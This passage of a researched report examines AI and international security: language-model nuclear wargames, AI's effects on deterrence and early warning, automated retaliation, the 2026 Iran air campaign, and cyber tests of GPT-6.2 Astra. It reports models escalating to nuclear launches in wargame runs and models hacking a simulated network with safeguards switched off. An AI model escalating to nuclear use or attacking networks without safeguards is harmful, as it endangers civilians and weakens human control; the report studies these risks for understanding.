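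In his simulations, a country tends to resort to nuclear first use when it is about to lose a regional conventional war, well before its own survival is in doubt. The strikes are usually limited. Most of the wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid heavy damage, and few end in a clear victory.

Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and from political and military analysis. That agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, because he had given the models lessons from wargames. Detail can make a scenario more relevant to a military planner without making the model's choices more accurate. RUSI's article presents the method as a way to explore possible paths to nuclear use, and explicitly not to predict it.

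### From a game to a real decision

Panda and Reddie's objection would matter less if language models influenced the people whose judgement wargames are supposed to study. Some officers already consult these models. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the US Army and Marine Corps have adopted them to help plan battles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants. The analyst in the Chinese ship case used a chatbot as part of ordinary work.

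A model can affect such decisions without having authority over weapons. If it drafts four options for a commander and none includes a concession, the commander may never discuss one, but may also reject all four. The games described here can show which options a model favours, but they don't measure how often its advice changes what a person does.

The games do allow comparisons. If two models play the same game under the same conditions, enough runs can show which one escalates more. If one model plays two versions that differ only in a deadline, the difference in its behaviour shows the deadline's effect in that game. A defence ministry could use such results to choose a model or rewrite its instructions.

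Comparisons between models may not hold under other conditions. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline, but in Touchent's final-round scenarios it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language. A ministry would learn most from tests with prompts and time limits close to those its officers will use.

Estimating the probability of war from a model's behaviour in games would also require knowing how often crises occur, how often leaders consult a model in them, what they ask, whether they follow the advice, and how the opponent responds. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 10 per cent of crises. If one government follows such advice one time in 50, the advice would lead to a strike in 1 crisis in 500. If another follows it one time in 5,000, the figure would be 1 in 50,000, a hundred times lower, even though the model's scores in games are the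 same.

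## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never recommends starting one. Deterrence works only if each side expects the other to retaliate even after a surprise attack. That expectation depends on the weapons that would survive the attack, known as the second-strike force. Missile submarines are the best-known example because they are hard to find. Russia, China and North Korea also mount missiles on large trucks that can move and hide.

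Suppose Arda and Belmar both have nuclear missiles, and Belmar's are well hidden. Arda gains nothing from a surprise attack, since Belmar could still destroy its cities. Belmar can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, because its missiles would survive an attack. This situation is called crisis stability. If Arda learns to find the missiles, it may be tempted to strike, and Belmar may feel it has to fire them before it loses them.

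AI could undermine this balance by helping to find hidden weapons, by introducing errors into warning and command systems, or by automating retaliation.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might help track missile trucks and submarines. Drones could watch a region for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence, fast enough to follow missile trucks almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research has already run a project, Task Force Ocean, that aimed to train software to track better than people can.

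An attacker would need to find almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. Suppose Belmar has 100 mobile launchers and Arda destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | The same, with a 5% chance that the whole system is fooled |
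|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 95% |

A 90 per cent success rate against hidden, moving targets would be a remarkable military achievement, but it would leave Belmar with about ten of its 100 launchers. At 99 per cent, one would survive on average. The chance that none survived would be 37 per cent, so Arda would be risking its cities on a less than even chance of success.

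The last column drops the assumption that each failure is independent. Arda's sensors feed the same software over the same communication links, and Belmar has a strong incentive to deceive them. It could build convincing decoys, corrupt the data on which Arda trains its software, or jam the links during an attack. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a trick fools the whole system and all 100 launchers survive, Arda faces a 5 per cent chance of full retaliation, however accurate its tracking and aim are otherwise. Peacetime tests may not reveal this weakness, because Belmar would save its best tricks for a war.

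Horowitz also describes several physical obstacles. Once a launcher has been spotted, its location has to reach a weapon, and the weapon has to reach the launcher. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Shorter-range weapons would narrow the search, but Arda would still have to hit all the launchers at nearly the same moment, before any survivors fired.

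Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones are small, which limits their power and endurance, and they can't easily send messages through seawater. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that navies would first need better batteries and smaller electronics, and AI alone wouldn't improve either enough.

### A century of research in ten years

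AI might, however, speed up the research that produces better batteries and sensors. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues, all at OpenAI (2026), imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

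The paper presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it does suggest one way such an advance could happen. Superconducting sensors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them impractical to scatter across an ocean. AI is beginning to help scientists search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February.

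Even after a breakthrough in submarine detection, navies would still have to build, place, power and connect the sensors, and faster research wouldn't speed up shipyards by the same factor. Doubling a magnetic sensor's range takes about eight times the sensitivity, because a hull's magnetic disturbance fades with roughly the cube of distance. The submarine's owner would also have AI, and Pruet and colleagues list better stealth coatings among the advances that could upset the military balance.

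In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) had already complained of "a great deal of hype" on this subject, especially from people in the AI industry. The example is still useful to planners because a government orders submarines decades ahead and can't replace them quickly if the assumption behind them proves wrong.

### When fear is enough

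Belmar's behaviour depends on what it believes Arda can do. Arda's own tests might show a 90 per cent success rate, which gives Arda no reason to attack. But if Belmar fears the true rate is 99.9 per cent, it will think it has a 90 per cent chance of losing every launcher.

Belmar could then send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis, which Arda might mistake for preparations to attack. It could let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Or it could adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Launch on warning would protect Belmar against a real surprise attack, but it would also mean acting on alerts that may be mostly false, as the earlier false-alarm calculation showed.

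Arda would struggle to calm these fears. To prove that its tracking is poor, it would have to show how the tracking works, and Belmar could use the details to hide better. Belmar might also suspect that Arda was holding something back.

Mistaken fears of this kind have done harm before. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that both beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

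A government worried about its nuclear deterrent can respond in safer ways if it has several years, by building more submarines or better decoys, though it might also consider preventive war. A sudden fear during a crisis is more dangerous, because changing the launch orders is one of the few things a government can do within hours.

### AI in warning and command systems

Nuclear command and control has used automation since the 1960s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Newer AI could do more of the interpretation, such as recognising a launch in satellite data or judging from many small signs that a rival is preparing one.

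The shortage of examples is a serious problem here. Developers can use millions of photographs to train software to recognise cats, but nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to use simulations to train software to detect one. The software would learn what the simulations' designers think an attack would look like.

The Soviet Union had trouble with a much simpler program, VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

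The wording of an AI system's output can also affect decisions, even with a person in the loop. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, gives the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. If the screen reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

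Good software could also make warning systems safer. Most published work takes a darker view: Herbert Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a chatbot-assisted search for writing since 2022 turned up several hundred results, with a mainly negative tone. But a count of opinions says little about how the systems would perform, and the possible benefits are specific:

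- **Time:** Suppose missiles will arrive in 15 minutes and crews need five to confirm the launch. If AI cuts this to two, the leader has 13 minutes to decide instead of ten.
- **Accuracy:** Fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances of a mistaken launch. Fewer missed attacks would make a surprise attack less tempting.
- **Security:** Software can search a country's own command networks for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

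The extra minutes help only if leaders use them to think. A government could instead use them to fire sooner, or new weapons could eliminate them. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI in their guidance, could evade sensors for longer and leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. That overstates the problem for countries with good warning satellites, which would still detect the rocket's heat at launch.

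The United States already requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. Depp and Scharre suggested in 2024 that it might apply the same principle to AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data. But the two systems' errors may not be independent if both were trained on simulations.

### What is publicly known about three countries

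In the United States, nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). The Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, including AI to protect command networks from hackers. The Air Force also wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III missile maintenance data, which is scattered across about 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (August 2026). None of these projects gives AI a role in launch decisions.

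Russia has gone further with automation, though its systems have not been shown to use AI. Its Perimeter system, described below, dates from the Soviet era, before modern machine learning. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose exact status and intended use remain unclear.

In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This suggests that using AI in nuclear decisions is not a public priority, but armed forces would probably keep their most sensitive nuclear work out of published requests.

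The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a much faster pace, with the American, Chinese and Russian militaries racing to put AI tools into both conventional forces and nuclear command. The known American projects fit Scharre and Depp's account better. There is too little public information about Russia and China to tell which account fits them.

### Automated retaliation

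The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. By most accounts, once officials had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

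A system that ensures nuclear retaliation even if a country's leaders are killed can make a crisis calmer, because leaders who know they have it have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But a sensor failure and a broken communication link on the same day could leave one junior officer to decide whether to launch.

A government that fires a nuclear missile has decided to attack, but it could send a nuclear-armed uncrewed bomber or submarine on patrol without having made that decision, and then lose contact with it. Depp and Scharre cite a 2017 case in which a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it.

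Automation could also serve an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Handing the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable, because the leader can no longer back down. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. The tactic works only if the other driver can still swerve, so it would fail if both sides automated their threats and neither could back down.

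*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports experiments on whether people would give in to such a threat. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns that it will use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. People control the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

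In the first study, with 800 members of the British public, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than other participants did. (The 2026 article gives the public effect as "over 13".) Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of other participants. In a second study, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, automated threats were again more believable, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

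The researchers then surveyed 117 British members of parliament (MPs). Each MP first read a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then both nuclear versions in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, people in control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
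| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

When the threat was automated, MPs didn't find it significantly more believable or more prone to accidents, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The survey didn't test either explanation. Making an explicit nuclear threat affected MPs more than automating it did.

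The scenario also removed the aggressor's hardest task, which is proving that the automated system is on. The researchers told every participant that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the system was on. A real government would find this very hard to prove without exposing its software, and rivals would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable suspicion might be enough to make a rival consider backing down, but their experiments never varied how certain people were. The evidence shows that automation could offer a modest advantage if others believed it was in place, which is a reason to worry about governments that are losing a war and have few other options.

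### Would leaders hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that leaders wouldn't let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians are usually confident in their own judgement, and a nuclear launch would be the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. American law calls for a person in the loop, and the Chinese and American presidents agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear strikes, because nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. AI is more useful in a conventional war, where it helps them find and hit thousands of moving targets.

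This is a strong case against a computer that launches nuclear weapons on its own authority. Even Perimeter, built by a government that feared a surprise attack, reportedly left the final step to an officer. The argument is weaker when a leader makes the decision but sees only information that AI has selected and summarised. AI Frontiers accepts that danger and predicts that AI will make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgement and shorter deadlines.

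Horowitz, Scharre and Depp agree that AI could improve early warning and that people should control any launch. Horowitz expects the greatest risk early on, when people trust a new technology too much. He expects them then to trust it too little, often after accidents, until experience brings their trust into line with what it can do. By contrast, Depp and Scharre worried in 2024 about "creeping automation", in which states add one function after another without agreed limits, so the danger could grow as the technology became familiar. In their 2026 update, they find that the Pentagon is adopting AI slowly and diplomacy has made modest progress, but that much work remains to turn promises of human control into practice.

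The last stage of Horowitz's model may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Operators can learn from thousands of days without an attack how often a system raises false alarms, but they can't learn how well it would detect a real attack because they have never seen one. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his model.

His other main argument is that a country's confidence in its second-strike force will largely determine the risks it takes. A government that trusts its submarines can keep slow, human procedures. North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. If so, better tracking could endanger the country that develops it. For example, if the United States learned to find most of North Korea's launchers, North Korea might respond by letting the rest fire with less human approval.

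## How could AI change which states and companies hold power?

AI could make a country stronger by helping it track an enemy's missile launchers, speed up weapons research, make cheap weapons more useful, grow its economy faster, and break into its rivals' networks. These gains shift the balance of power only if rivals can't match them.

All of this takes more than a good model. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* that a model is software, so it will probably spread if its owner allows it. Using a model on a national scale takes inference compute (the computing capacity to run it), laboratories, factories and people who can act on the results. Two countries with the same model could therefore end up with very different amounts of power.

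### Faster science and new weapons

Inventions with no military purpose have often changed the balance of power. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude. It also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. AI could lead to more such surprises, because researchers in every field can use it.

Private companies pay for most of this effort. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025, while the largest American cloud companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on computing infrastructure for AI. People disagree about how much faster science will become. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind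 Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if its accurate predictions lead researchers to keep wrong theories for longer.

As with submarine detection, research is only part of fielding a new weapon. Suppose a missile takes four years of research and eight years of testing, production and training. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the missile enters service after 8.4 years instead of 12.

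### Cheap weapons and RAND's four competitions

AI can fly aircraft that used to need a pilot, so armed forces can build them more cheaply and afford to lose them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, examines this change and three others. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes its findings.

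| Competition | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Quantity versus quality | AI favours large numbers of cheaper weapons over a few excellent ones |
| Hiding versus finding | AI improves surveillance, but it also improves decoys and deception, so the fog of war may thicken |
| Centralised versus decentralised command | Neither extreme wins; senior leaders should still set the aims and let local units decide how to achieve them |
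| Cyber offence versus cyber defence | Defenders could gain more, if AI removes flaws from software before anyone uses it |

The argument about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of battle from the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. Suppose 300 jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, fight 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

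RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s, so the winning side would have spent a third less than the loser.

However, the law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the same drones arrive in two equal waves, the jets win and about 200 jets survive. A country that buys cheap drones also needs software and communications that can bring them together under fire, and factories that can replace its losses. RAND treats a ninefold advantage as about the most that quality can achieve against a capable opponent. That limit comes from comparing a German jet with an American propeller fighter in 1945, so it is weak evidence for future aircraft.

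RAND's case for hiding rests partly on cheap decoys, which can plainly waste an enemy's time and missiles. RAND also argues, less convincingly, that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", a term for problems that no known method can always solve quickly. Software often finds good answers to NP-hard problems such as planning delivery routes, and a commander rarely needs a perfect one.

The report argues that military command is limited more by information than by reasoning ability. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so a better AI system at either end still can't use facts that never reach it.

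### What AI achieved in the air war against Iran

The American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 was the first large test of some of these ideas. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors, to identify important targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was used with Maven, and The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a Washington Post report that this was Claude's first use in major war operations.

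The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* discusses claims that they struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, a pace it considers impossible for people alone. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which is about 2 per cent of the 1,000 an hour that the US Air Force wants to reach with AI.

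Striking many targets did not make Iran give in. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, written during the campaign, calls it tactically impressive but notes that the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and Iran was still retaliating across the region. The campaign's speed may also have contributed to civilian deaths. On the first day, the strike on Minab hit a primary school and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Three senators later asked inspectors general to investigate. Arquilla blames outdated data and the failure to check newer satellite images, though AI's role in the mistake is unconfirmed.

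Arquilla argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, with or without AI. If so, the campaign shows the limits of bombing more than the limits of AI. He finds AI more useful on the battlefield in Ukraine, where one operator can guide several drones towards their targets. AI then takes over for the final attack, so the drones can keep going when Russian jamming cuts the radio link.

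Iran also had some help from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that a Shanghai company, MizarVision, published AI-labelled satellite pictures of American forces. Iran later attacked several of the sites shown. It may have found them by other means, but the pictures were free, and Iran didn't need a leading model or a large data centre to use them.

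### Economic growth

A richer country can buy more weapons, support more allies and survive a longer war. If two economies start at the same size and grow at 2 and 5 per cent a year, the faster-growing one will be twice as large as the other after about 24 years. If AI raised the faster rate to 20 per cent, this would take about four years.

Growth that fast would probably require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Pavel and colleagues define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That result depends on AGI needing a training run only 2,500 times larger than any so far. Measured effects are much smaller, such as the 14 per cent rise in the productivity of workers using AI tools found in research cited by Pavel and colleagues.

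Businesses also have to change how they work before a better model makes them much more productive. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The larger gains came later, after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors. A country could build the most data centres and still grow more slowly than one whose businesses adapt sooner. It could also spend too much on an approach to AI that turns out badly, leaving less money for everything else.

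### Cyberattacks and espionage

The newest models are much better at hacking than older ones. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the network without deliberately leaving a way in, and expected it to withstand attacks for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

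Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test was easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less progress on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

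GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50, so the cost of computing power would hardly limit a government that wanted to attack thousands of networks. The government would still need a capable model without safeguards and a way to use what it stole before the victim noticed. Stolen war plans, for example, are much less useful once the victim has changed them.

RAND expects defenders to benefit in the long run because they can use the same models to find flaws first. But they also have to install the repairs, and many organisations run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. Attackers could therefore gain the advantage for some years even if RAND is right. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess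 their resilience now.

### Does ten times the computing power give ten times the results?

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing capacity could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The answer depends on how quickly the returns to additional computing power diminish. Suppose that research output is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, ten times the computing power would give ten times the output, and with a lower exponent it would give less.

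| Exponent | Output from ten times the computing power | Computing power needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |

At an exponent of 0.3, the leading country would make ten years' worth of discoveries in five years, and its rival might keep up by copying the important ones. At 0.7, the leader would make 25 years' worth in those five years, and many of its rival's weapons could be out of date before they entered service. Nobody knows the exponent, and it probably varies between fields, since a mathematician can check a proof on a computer but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

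The gains from more computing power could also come suddenly, with little change for years and then a great deal once AI can do the last few tasks. One reason is that a task people still have to do can hold up everything else. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, discusses such bottlenecks in a LessWrong post about AI and coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If people must still do half of the work at their old speed, even an AI system that does the rest instantly can only double the output. If they must do a tenth, the limit is ten times the output, and if they must do a hundredth, it is a hundred times.

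Planning could also produce a jump. If each extra move a military planner considers triples the number of possibilities, ten times the computing power lets the planner look only about two moves further ahead, which is usually a small gain. But if Arda can see nine moves ahead and Belmar only seven, Arda can offer bait that does its harm on the eighth move, and Belmar will take it. Pruet and colleagues call this a trap. Real wars are less predictable than this example, so long plans often fail for other reasons.

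Pruet and colleagues distinguish gradual from abrupt progress and describe a case in between, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. Hacking may be one of them. But gradual improvement in the models could also explain the sudden success on Zero Energy. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model completes each one 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If the model improves to 99 per cent per step, the attack succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so the network's owner still sees the danger appear almost at once.

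### How long could a lead last?

The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. The real gap may be different, because the leading labs have stronger models they have not released.

The United States is trying to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Chinese companies could avoid earlier restrictions by using advanced chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year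 or more, if it loses all access to these chips.

Chip controls affect the use of AI as well as its development. A Chinese company that obtained a copy of the best American model would still need enough chips to run it for millions of users. But Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain, so the controls depend on its allies. They also say it is unclear whether a country has to lead in AI to benefit from it or can do nearly as well by following closely.

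A developer's lead in AI could grow if its models help it build better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speed-up.

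The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. But even a modest difference in pace widens the gap over time. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower doesn't. A year later, the gap equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower had doubled its pace too, the gap would still be six months of progress at the old pace, which the follower could now cover in three months.

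Falling AI costs help states and companies that are behind. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing capacity could, in about 11 months, do as much AI work as its rival can do now, at today's quality.

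How much a lead in AI helps depends on the task. Breaking into a particular network takes a certain level of skill, so an attacker who reaches that level a year after a rival can still succeed if the owner hasn't improved the defences. In an air battle, each side has to beat the other's current weapons, so last year's best software may lose.

Armed forces may also waste a lead by adopting AI slowly. Many of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Recent reports suggest that the tools are spreading quickly. The Week says Maven and Claude are used together daily across most of the American military, and Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, write that AI is spreading widely and being put to new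 military and intelligence uses. But to follow RAND's recommendations, the US military would have to do more than adopt new tools. After decades of buying small numbers of very expensive weapons, it would have to accept heavy losses of cheap drones and invest in deception.

### RAND's eight futures for AGI

Pavel and colleagues wrote scenarios about AGI in which a central question is whether one country can keep a lead. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains power as a result.

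| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

High costs and strict chip controls would favour the bottom row, while cheap training and open sharing would favour the top row. In Cold War 2, for example, AI removes the United States' clear economic and military edge over China, and both countries keep developing AGI as fast as they can because each fears falling behind.

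All four outcomes appear in both rows, so the number of developers doesn't determine who gains. The Coalition scenario also depends on American businesses adopting AGI quickly, allies cooperating on chips, and developers keeping the technology under control. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, mainly in AI, and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so readers can use the table to find the assumptions behind a forecast but not to judge which future is most likely.

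### Companies with powers that governments want

The strongest AI models belong to companies, so governments have to negotiate for them. According to CNAS, the Pentagon demanded access to Claude without guardrails in early 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned against domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that American forces used AI in the strikes on Iran anyway. Claude's role in that war suggests that the government could not replace it immediately, but also that a company's objections may have little effect once its model is part of a military system.

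A dispute in December 2026 concerned weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had used their models to find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and secret messages. The companies told the government about the weaknesses. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to pause this research. Any further work would go to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. The companies had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

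On 5 December the companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

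The public therefore can't tell how much pressure the agency applied. But the companies made discoveries that could help a state read its rivals' secrets, and they decided who inside their organisations could see those discoveries. The government still has powers the companies lack, such as passing laws, restricting exports and classifying information. Neither side may be able to keep the discoveries to itself for long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few labs.

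Companies also control much of what outsiders know about how fast AI is advancing. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company had the right to remove confidential information from their report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. A foreign government that reads the report learns that an American company may be improving its models twice as fast as before, but can't see the evidence that was removed.

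## When would AI give a government a reason to start a war?

A foreign government that reads METR's report might conclude that its position will be weaker next year than today. It could try to catch up, ask for an agreement, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. The bargaining theory of war, introduced earlier, helps explain when a government would attack.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

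War destroys lives and property, so rivals can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states still fail to reach one.

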